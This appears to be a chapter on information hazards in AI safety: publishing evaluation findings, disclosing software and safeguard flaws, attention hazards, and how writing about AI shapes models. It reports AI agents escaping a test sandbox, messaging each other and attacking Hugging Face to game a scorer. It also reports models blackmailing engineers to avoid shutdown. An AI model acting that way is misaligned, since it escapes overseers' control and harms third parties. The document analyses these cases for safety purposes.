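The details depend on what the developer and the evaluator agree to before work begins. Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for telling the public about an embedded assessment. In all four, they assume that the evaluator privately gives the developer its full findings.

| Arrangement | What the public learns | Who may redact | When the developer may block publication |
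|---|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Not applicable | Nothing is due for publication |
| Statement | The developer's name, and the purpose and dates of the review | Not applicable | The findings stay private in every case |
| Summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | The developer may request redactions; the evaluator keeps editorial control | Only under an exit clause |
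| Detailed report | The same, with methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions | As for a summary | Only under an exit clause |

A bare statement that a review took place may mislead readers, because they can assume the result was good. A summary is quicker to prepare than a detailed report and reveals less sensitive information, but it doesn't let readers judge the evidence. A detailed report does, but it leads to longer arguments over what to remove.

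For either kind of report, the developer gets a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for redactions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a developer should be able to remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. The limit on removing unfavourable findings is important because almost any bad news could be called commercially sensitive, since it may reduce the company's sales. The evaluator can help enforce this limit by stating whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

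An *exit clause* lets the developer block publication of a review's findings, but the review's purpose and dates must still be disclosed to the public. Suppose developers host ten reviews and block the three that go badly. Without the disclosure requirement, readers would see only seven reassuring reports. With it, they also see three notices without findings, and may suspect the worst about those reviews. A developer with a mildly bad report would then often do better to publish it.

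Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, which developers could redact only narrowly and could not block. Developers would also publish which recommendations they accept and explain any they refuse. This is a sensible standard for companies that cite outside reviews as evidence of safety. A new kind of review might reasonably start with a summary, since the participants won't yet know which details are dangerous.

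### How METR's reviews handled redaction

METR included findings from its work at Anthropic in a wider study of four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's announcement, reposted as Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each approve which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that METR left out some of the supporting context without a specific notice.

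An unofficial summary, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), adds that any company could have withdrawn silently before publication, and METR would then have treated it as if it had never taken part. If that is correct, readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left.

OpenAI had wider powers when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how its agents had come to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI used this power to protect its intellectual property in several ways:

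- METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in public, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases;
- OpenAI removed some figures, including detail about the length of the agents' records;
- it also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved.

METR again stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This assurance is useful because METR had seen the missing material and readers hadn't, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what is important. METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with companies and didn't want to discourage others from inviting investigators in. It said these concerns had affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims. It took no payment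 from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

A commenter on the forum version of the *Brief independent investigation* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the editorial independence and access of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require this for serious incidents. The criticism of the terms seems right, but OpenAI was more open in practice than the terms required. The investigators had planned to spend two days on its premises. After they complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them more than a thousand full records.

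A review's limited scope can leave out more than redactions remove. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators would cover. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR disclosed these exclusions. Since a company doesn't need to redact what the evaluators never examined, the exclusions matter at least as much as the statement about redactions.

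### Who may release it, and when

A company's competitors are the people most likely to exploit its secrets. They may get some of the same information anyway, by hiring its staff or running similar experiments. They are much less likely to discover an embarrassing finding on their own, but they can also do less with it. The public can't discover such a finding independently either, so for this type of secret, the fact that it would otherwise stay hidden is a reason to disclose it.

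Launch dates and training methods lose their value with time, but customers' data can remain sensitive for as long as the customers are alive. A safety finding may become less sensitive once the company fixes the fault, which is a good reason to put a date for wider release in an NDA, as Navaie proposes for restricted research. Without such a date, the evaluator may still have to keep the finding secret after disclosure could no longer do harm.

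The company normally decides whether to release its own information, and someone who accepted that information in confidence should have a better reason to disclose it than a general belief in openness. Someone with a legal right to report does not need the company's permission to do so. A confidential report to the attorney general also reduces the unilateralist's curse, because an official can check the claim before anyone publishes it.

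The hardest case is in the letter's fourth principle, where someone has tried the proper routes, nothing has happened and the danger is still serious. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the public, so that person would be acting on conscience and might face legal consequences. They should first consult a lawyer and ask someone knowledgeable who is already entitled to see the evidence whether it supports the claim. If they go public, they should reveal the danger and enough evidence to make it credible, but leave out any training methods, customers' data and unfixed flaws that the warning doesn't need.

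## Security details: when disclosure helps the defender

Security details differ from most other hazardous information because telling the right person can remove the danger. A pathogen's genome is just as dangerous after a careful scientist has read it, but a programmer who learns of a flaw can often repair it. People working on AI safety deal with three kinds of security detail:

- flaws in ordinary software, which AI systems now find in large numbers;
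- weaknesses in an AI system's own safeguards, which let users get help that the developer meant the system to refuse;
- facts about how a laboratory protects its models and tests.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers handle software flaws by a routine called *coordinated disclosure*:

1. The finder checks that the flaw is real and reports it privately to the people who maintain the program.
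2. The maintainers write a fix, or *patch*, and release it.
3. Users install the patch.
4. The finder publishes the details after a set period.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the maintainers finish one in time. If they patch the flaw on day 80, the details come out around day 125, but if they never patch it, the details come out on day 90. The delay after a patch gives users time to update. The 90-day deadline puts pressure on maintainers who would rather ignore the problem, and if they still don't fix it, publication warns users that the program is faulty. Companies don't always accept the deadline. Google and Microsoft clashed over a rigid 90-day policy in 2015, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

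Disclosing a flaw helps the defender when there is someone to tell, that person can fix the flaw, and most of the danger goes away once users install the fix. The Paraphrase Project's disclosure to DNA companies met all three conditions, so the companies had patches long before the paper appeared.

### Flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described a few patched flaws in detail, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. They withheld details of the rest because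 more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. They admitted that withholding these details made some of their claims hard to verify.

As a partial solution, they published a *hash* of some of the withheld findings. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Changing one letter of the text changes the code completely, and nobody can practically work back from the code to the text. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is the same.

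Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public ledger of these hashes. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainers, readers see only the hash and a date. After the report, they also see how serious the flaw is. When the disclosure period ends, they learn the program's name and the type of flaw. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger, so Anthropic can't hide its mistakes by deleting them.

Publishing hashes of undisclosed flaws is a clever way to make secrecy more accountable, and it could be useful well beyond software. But a hash doesn't prove that a flaw is real, since anyone can hash a false claim. Until the details are published, the main evidence is that outside security firms, hired by Anthropic, confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. The dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared, so a sceptic would need an independent copy of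 the ledger to check the timing.

Patching has been much slower than finding. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12 per cent. In May it had counted patches for 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, or 14 per cent. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it. Some of the reports were also only days old, so maintainers had had little time to patch them. Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out flaws that nobody has patched yet, so it makes patching look faster than it is.

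VulnCheck, a security company, worried that attackers would find and use many of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. But some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Both complaints seem fair. Faster reporting helps maintainers who have time to act, and Anthropic sends unchecked findings to those who ask. For maintainers without time, another hundred reports would mostly lengthen the queue, and money or help writing patches would be more useful. Companies repairing their own code move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

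The companies with early access had asked for confidentiality agreements, which limited what they could tell other defenders. Tech Brew, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that important information could spread. Standard disclosure deadlines would then apply to far more flaws at once than security teams are used to. If a team had 90 days to fix 200 flaws and could fix only one a day, a strict deadline would expose 110 unpatched flaws. Finders could stagger their reports, starting with the most serious flaws, without giving up deadlines altogether.

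AI also makes the period after a patch's release more dangerous. A patch shows attackers roughly where the mistake was, and users who haven't installed it are still exposed. In one test, Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws that Firefox's developers had already patched. It produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the test. Keeping the finder's notes secret for another 45 days gives users little protection from an attacker with such a model, and installing patches faster would protect them better.

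### When nobody can install a fix

Unlike a software maker, a company that runs its own AI model can change the model or its filters for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install an update. But the change may block only the request that a researcher reported, while slightly different requests still work. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview. Reporting a weakness in such safeguards can improve them, but often won't lead to a complete fix.

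Models with public weights are harder still to fix. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall copies of the old one or make anyone switch. As with the master-key system, the only fix is replacement, but here the people with the faulty copies may prefer them.

| Where the weakness is | Who can act | What a fix achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | The maintainers, then every user | Removes most of the danger once users install it |
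| Safeguards of a model the developer runs | The developer | Protects everyone at once, but similar requests may still work |
| Safeguards of a model with public weights | The developer, for new versions only | Leaves existing copies unchanged |
| A laboratory's own defences | The laboratory | Usually removes the danger as soon as staff make the change |

A 90-day deadline makes little sense where no fix is possible. Publishing everything on day 90 would help attackers without helping anyone repair the model, but permanent silence would leave the public trusting a safeguard that doesn't work. In this case a researcher can usually publish how often the safeguard fails and on what kind of request, but leave out the wording that defeats it. Security analyst Paul Scharre said in Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) that he would consider withholding a harmful finding that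 is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. That describes the exact wording but not the failure rate.

When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the best time to report a weakness is before the release. A tester who finds that users could easily remove the safeguards can still persuade the developer to delay, or to offer the model only through the developer's own service. After release, the same finding mainly helps people decide whether to publish the next model.

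### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must show that an attacker could use a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates of the incident.

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
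|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission | Some OpenAI staff |
| 6 July | OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory, a program its agents had broken into | JFrog, which makes Artifactory |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI published a first notice | The public |
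| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs | The public |

Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. It published its full account 36 days after that. The more serious delay was inside the company. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents taking ExploitGym, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI investigated again after an outage in early July, but the managers responsible for security didn't realize that agents were exchanging messages. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such signs.

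OpenAI was right to tell JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. Two days later, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw. Coordinated disclosure removes flaws one at a time, so it offers little protection against an attacker who can find another within days. To protect against such an attacker, OpenAI needed to isolate its agents better and stop the test when the alarms went off.

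OpenAI's first notice was incomplete and partly wrong. OpenAI (2026) said its models had been trying to get the test's solutions, but METR and Redwood concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored their answers so they could fool the scorer. OpenAI was still right to publish early, with its findings labelled preliminary, because other companies could start checking their own test environments. The correction also shows why it is useful to let outsiders read the records.

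In its report, OpenAI gives a fairly full account of the attack and admits the missed alarms, but it leaves some things out. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report contains no computer code and doesn't give the instructions the agents received. It also omits the more alarming examples of the agents' messages, which OpenAI staff had shown at a conference on 5 August. Hugging Face's own account, published on 29 July, includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1", and METR left out the names of services that nobody had yet linked to the attack.

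Withholding those names seems reasonable, since OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners directly and had found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the misuse of one user's account. Omitting the instructions is harder to justify on security grounds. Other laboratories need to know whether some phrase in them encouraged the agents, and an attacker would learn very little from them. METR partly made up for the omission by reporting that agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else.

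Commenters on the forum version of the *Brief independent investigation* objected to OpenAI's control over redactions. They also objected that METR and Redwood had to answer a fixed list of seven questions and couldn't run the model responsible for most of the attack. One suspected that OpenAI was protecting research secrets about that model. OpenAI said it had locked the model away even from its own researchers, which is a sensible precaution, but investigators could probably have used supervised experiments to answer questions that they can't answer from old records. METR has since called for future investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. As Platformer noted, OpenAI didn't have to publish this much, so the next company to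 have such an accident could publish much less.

### Keeping tests secret from the models

A test of an AI system loses its value if the answers were in the system's training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include a published test and its solutions. The model may then pass by reproducing memorised solutions, and testers will overestimate its ability. If the test measures whether a model behaves safely, a model that recognises the questions may give the desired answers and behave differently elsewhere.

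Carlini and colleagues ruled out memorisation by asking Mythos Preview to find undiscovered flaws in real software. But each flaw works only once as this kind of test, because later models may train on the published details.

The attack on Hugging Face showed that models can also learn from information about the scoring. The agents read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version apparently made no such check. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, so they could have cheated successfully within hours. Instead, they spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist. During the attack, they also downloaded private files from another security test, CyberGym. A laboratory that wants to keep its tests secret therefore has to protect them from the models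 as well as from thieves and competitors.

Outsiders can look for mistakes in a test only if they can see it. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. An honest model that solved every solvable task would score only about 60 to 70 per cent, which a reader unaware of the problem might mistake for mediocre performance. The impossible tasks also gave the agents a strong reason to cheat, and two forum readers wanted developers to stop using the test. They could not have made that criticism if ExploitGym had been entirely secret.

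A developer could keep the questions private and still let people check them. It could show the full test to outside experts in confidence, publish a few sample questions it no longer uses, and release the rest when it retires the test. It could also publish a hash of the questions before testing begins. Once the developer released the questions, anyone could use the hash to confirm that it hadn't replaced the difficult ones after seeing the results.

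### Safe harbours and shared reports

The case for secrecy is strongest while a flaw is unfixed and few people know about it. But if only the company knows, it may never fix the flaw. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, used OpenAI's notice of the attack to argue that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He is right that defenders need information from one another, but that doesn't require publishing a flaw's details before it is fixed.

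Outsiders can only report weaknesses if they can safely look for them. Someone who tests an AI system's safeguards may break the developer's terms of use, and the developer could close their account or sue. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and his colleagues proposed that AI companies offer both a legal safe harbour and a technical one, which would protect testers' accounts from suspension.

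A criminal could claim to be a tester, but a company could reduce this risk by protecting only people who report promptly and don't touch other customers' data. This wouldn't be enough for the most dangerous subjects, since someone who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon still has the explanation after reporting the weakness. Testers should have to register before they work on those subjects. Anthropic already does something similar in computer security, where approved professionals can use its models without some of the usual safeguards.

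A company's reporting rules can also be too restrictive. In one version of the rules for its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. A fixed deadline, like the one Anthropic sets for other people's software, would be fairer because researchers wouldn't have to depend on how quickly the company replied.

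The same weakness may affect several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* tells researchers to report it to each company separately. This is simple for Anthropic but takes the researcher more time, and a company they overlook may never hear about the weakness. If one company then announces a fix, attackers may try the same attack on the others. In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, along with shared arrangements for passing reports to everyone affected. A shared system could also set a single publication date. It would attract thieves, so it should hold only descriptions of unfixed weaknesses, and the people who need the working examples should keep them.

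### Who could misuse the details, and who should release them

Exploiting a software flaw used to take considerable skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Almost anyone can copy wording that defeats safeguards. Few people could use facts about a laboratory's defences, but a state or criminal group might use them to steal a whole model. Since the July attack, the laboratory's own agents also count as possible attackers.

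Attackers are increasingly likely to find software flaws themselves as strong models spread, which is a reason to tell maintainers sooner. They may well find weaknesses in a popular chatbot's safeguards too, because so many people try. They are much less likely to work out a laboratory's internal defences or the answers to a private test, so keeping these secret is more useful.

A software flaw stays dangerous until users install the patch, and a weakness in a model's safeguards stays dangerous until the developer repairs it or withdraws the model. If the model's weights are public, the weakness may last as long as anyone keeps a copy. A laboratory can change its defences at any time, and test answers stop being sensitive once nobody uses the test.

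Anyone who finds a flaw can usually publish it alone, so the unilateralist's curse applies, especially now that several people with similar models may find the same flaw. The finder should first tell the people who can fix it, and should agree a publication date with them instead of giving them an indefinite veto. If no fix exists, the finder and the developer should ask an independent security expert which details the public needs, and set a date to reconsider publishing the rest.

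## Attention hazards: how pointing at a danger can increase it

A warning can increase a danger by drawing attention to it. Someone who finds a security flaw can withhold the details until there is a fix, but someone who wants to warn people that germ weapons could kill a city, or that AI could become enormously powerful, often has no details to withhold. The warning itself can show hostile people where to look and inspire ambitious ones. Text about dangerous AI may also teach AI systems trained on it how AI systems behave.

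### Showing an enemy where to look

Bostrom explains that attention hazards arise because there are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker with limited money and staff can try only a few. If a country's experts mostly discuss viral attacks, an attacker may infer that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better the experts are at identifying their country's worst vulnerabilities, the more their conclusions help an enemy.

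Suppose an attacker can pursue one of 50 schemes, only one of which would work. Picking at random gives a 2 per cent chance of choosing it. If defenders publicly worry about five schemes, including the one that works, and the attacker picks from those, the chance rises to 20 per cent, even though nobody has published any technical details. The attacker still has to carry out the scheme. A warning about the wrong scheme lowers the attacker's chance by leading them to pursue one that fails.

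The best-known example is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, sent to al-Qaida's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the journalist Alan Cullison found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul, which the seller claimed had been stolen from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri had been reading a book on biological weapons, and wrote that al-Qaida had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Western officials, he explained, kept worrying aloud about how easily someone could make such weapons from ordinary materials.

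Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then the US defence secretary, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the sugar allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

Attackers seldom record where they got an idea, so the memo is unusually direct evidence that Western worries increased al-Qaida's interest in biological weapons, though it is weaker evidence that the group would otherwise have overlooked them. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaida's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, also included a committee for such weapons. The committee may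 have been thinking of nuclear or chemical weapons, so Zawahiri could still have been right that the group had overlooked biological ones. But he was also trying to persuade a colleague, and citing the enemy's fear strengthened his case.

The memo is even weaker evidence of capability. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist couldn't obtain a harmful strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaida to abandon it. An account from Harvard's Belfer Center calls the project sophisticated, and a US commission concluded in 2005 that it had got further than intelligence agencies first thought, but it could still have been a long way from producing a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money and still didn't manage to build a true weapon of mass destruction,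 according to an article in CTC Sentinel (2026).

Cohen's claim was greatly exaggerated, and a false claim isn't strictly an information hazard. It may even have led al-Qaida to waste some effort. But making a weapon sound easy is a poor way to warn people about it, since an accurate account of the difficulties might put some attackers off. Officials who want money for defence will be tempted to leave the difficulties out.

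### The friend who accepts half the argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worried about listeners who mean well. In Cold Takes' *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a 2023 post on his blog, he told a simplified story of how a warning about AI can go wrong:

1. You want a friend to care about AI risk. Your argument is that AI could become extremely powerful within your lifetimes, and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous.
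2. Your friend won't care about the danger without first believing in the power, so you start with the power.
3. That part is easier to understand, and your friend accepts it before grasping why haste is dangerous.
4. Your friend decides that people or countries they like had better build powerful AI first, and runs off to help.

The friend has adopted what Karnofsky calls the *competition frame*, in which the main concern is whether the right or the wrong people will build powerful AI first. You were hoping for the *caution frame*, where the worry is that a rush to build it will end badly for everyone. The two frames often imply opposite actions. Someone in the caution frame might try to build trust between the major powers and discourage investment in AI, while someone in the competition frame might want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up a laboratory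 whose leaders seem wise.

Karnofsky's earlier Cold Takes post, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, explained why he expected too many people to choose competition. Helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a shared accident, and people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favourite company can also be lucrative, and a rival country is easier to fear than an AI system with its own goals. Karnofsky took both the competition frame and the shared-accident frame seriously and was unsure which was more useful.

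He wrote in 2023 that he had seen something like the friend's story happen in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples. He was particularly worried about people in and around governments, especially in national security. Readers can't check these cases, so they have to look for public ones, such as the founding of AI laboratories by people who took the warnings seriously.

The story also leaves out people who understand the whole argument and hurry anyway. Karnofsky acknowledged in the earlier post that someone in the caution frame might want one country to rush into a clear lead so that it could slow down later. A better explanation of the danger won't stop that person, because the disagreement is about strategy.

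### Which messages Karnofsky would spread

Karnofsky thought two messages were risky on their own. One is that powerful AI is important and may arrive soon, which can lead to a race to build it. The other is that AI is dangerous, with little explanation of how, or with the emphasis on whichever risks are easiest to understand. This can lead to the same race, because calling AI dangerous suggests that it is powerful. Someone with a vague idea of the danger may also relax too soon, when a problem they had heard about goes away but a worse one remains.

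He preferred messages that are harder to turn into a reason for racing.

| Message | What it should help people see |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI could threaten all humans, including those who build it | Getting there first may not protect anyone |
| AI systems could behave deceptively | Reassuring tests may be misleading |
| Developers should show that a powerful system is safe before deploying it | The burden of proof belongs to the developer |
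| Alignment research is interesting and good for the world | Talented people have something better to do than race |
| Companies and other institutions may need to act in unusual ways | Ordinary commercial incentives may not produce enough care |
| The world isn't ready for this | The right reaction is humility, even if the technology is exciting |

The first message is probably the most useful, since it directly contradicts the friend's conclusion. Films have made it familiar but also made it sound silly. Karnofsky therefore wanted communicators to explain how an AI system might come to have dangerous goals, well enough that listeners could defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. He expected this to work better through repeated conversations with people who already trust the speaker than through viral posts.

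Holden Karnofsky faced this problem with his series of posts, *The Most Important Century*, which argued that AI could soon transform the world. He chose a title with a long time frame because he expected it to excite the people he wanted to reach more than the people he worried about. He brought up misaligned AI in two pieces before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he wrote at length about the danger of overrating competition. The final piece advised readers against being too eager to act. He also accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them, because he thought people who came to him would consider the subject more carefully. He didn't claim to have got every trade-off right.

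These precautions take little effort and seem sensible, but there is no evidence that they changed what readers did. The title also relied on Karnofsky's forecasts that AI of this kind had a little over a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50 per cent chance by 2060. Someone who expects it within a few years couldn't honestly talk about a century. A survey experiment could test the rest of his advice fairly cheaply. Researchers could give different groups the same facts in different orders, then ask them whether their country should speed up its AI programme or seek an agreement to slow down.

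Other communicators have deliberately tried to get officials' attention. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models, including its own model Claude, blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give policymakers something visceral, so that the risk would feel real to people who had never considered it. The example fits Karnofsky's advice because it shows AI acting against the people in charge of it. But it is also another story about a scheming machine, and it may end up in future models' training data.

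### When the reader is an AI system

The public text that language models learn from includes novels about murderous computers and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. A model playing the part of an AI assistant may draw on those descriptions. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the idea that writing about badly behaved AI makes real AI systems behave worse.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four versions of a small language model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. The first version learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text with most discussion of AI removed, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters, which together made up about 9 per cent of the data. The other two learned from the ordinary text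 plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions with two options, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose between making it share the developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left out the rest to see whether any effect would spread to new situations.

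| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have made the model worse, since removing it lowered the share of misaligned answers in both columns. Adding more bad examples had a smaller effect, raising the share by 6 percentage points for the situations in the documents and leaving it unchanged for the others. The good examples had by far the largest effect. A model that guessed at random would give misaligned answers 50 per cent of the time, so the answers from the model with the bad examples look closer to random than to consistently misaligned.

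Developers normally follow this first stage with post-training, which teaches a model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. After post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has been trained on more examples of it. However, some of the harm survived post-training when they added the bad examples only late in the first stage.

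The models were far weaker than the leading ones, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. The test was a choice between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world. The biggest gap for a writer is that the filter removed science fiction, news and safety research together, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from warnings. The bad examples came to about 5.5 billion tokens, and a 5,000-word essay is roughly a millionth of that, so one person's decision to publish an essay will make almost no difference unless many others copy it.

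Anthropic's investigation of the blackmail tests offers similar evidence. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included almost no autonomous tool use. Faced with an unfamiliar dilemma in the test, Claude fell back on what it had learned earlier about how AI systems behave, most likely from science fiction. In a related test of sabotage, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI another name. Further training on stories about admirable AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

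This is a company's study of its own models, and a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. Some news coverage was less careful, including Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. In October 2026 Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause. The corrected version also says that later models may have read about the blackmail test during training. If so, publicity has made the test less useful for testing models, although it also made the test useful for persuading policymakers.

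*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that later training can easily override what a model has learned from documents. The researchers invented a world in which dispatchers choose ships for trading runs, and trained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed to favour profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the second model still endorsed the charter about as much as the first.

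The researchers weren't testing frightening stories about AI, but a few good examples could presumably override bad expectations as easily as a few bad ones overrode good expectations. The text a model is first trained on probably has the most influence in situations that its later training covers poorly or ambiguously. Kutasov and colleagues think this happened with blackmail. Developers, unlike writers, can fill those gaps in the later training.

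In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of good behavior while leaving the frightening text in place worked much better than removing text about AI. Many of these examples described an AI system considering a harmful option before rejecting it. Safety researchers therefore have little reason to stop writing about how AI might misbehave. Tice and colleagues do suggest that developers might filter detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning out of the training data, since these could help a model detect when someone is watching. People could still read the filtered research.

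### The cost of silence, and how suppression backfires

Keeping quiet about a danger also leaves defenders uninformed. Al-Qaida's anthrax programme struggled partly because it couldn't recruit scientists with access to collections of dangerous microbes, and Pita and Gunaratna recommend better security at laboratories that hold them. Governments are unlikely to pay for that security if nobody will explain the threat. Karnofsky similarly thought that a world without warnings about AI might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but would have been worse on balance because hardly anyone would have been working on the risks.

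Trying to silence people can draw more attention to their idea than it had before. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The AI safety community's own example dates from July 2010, when a user called Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He imagined that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. If the argument were right, reading it could put someone in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, angrily deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea for several years. The ban made people on other websites curious. They called the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary serpent that kills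 with a glance, and journalists eventually wrote about it too.

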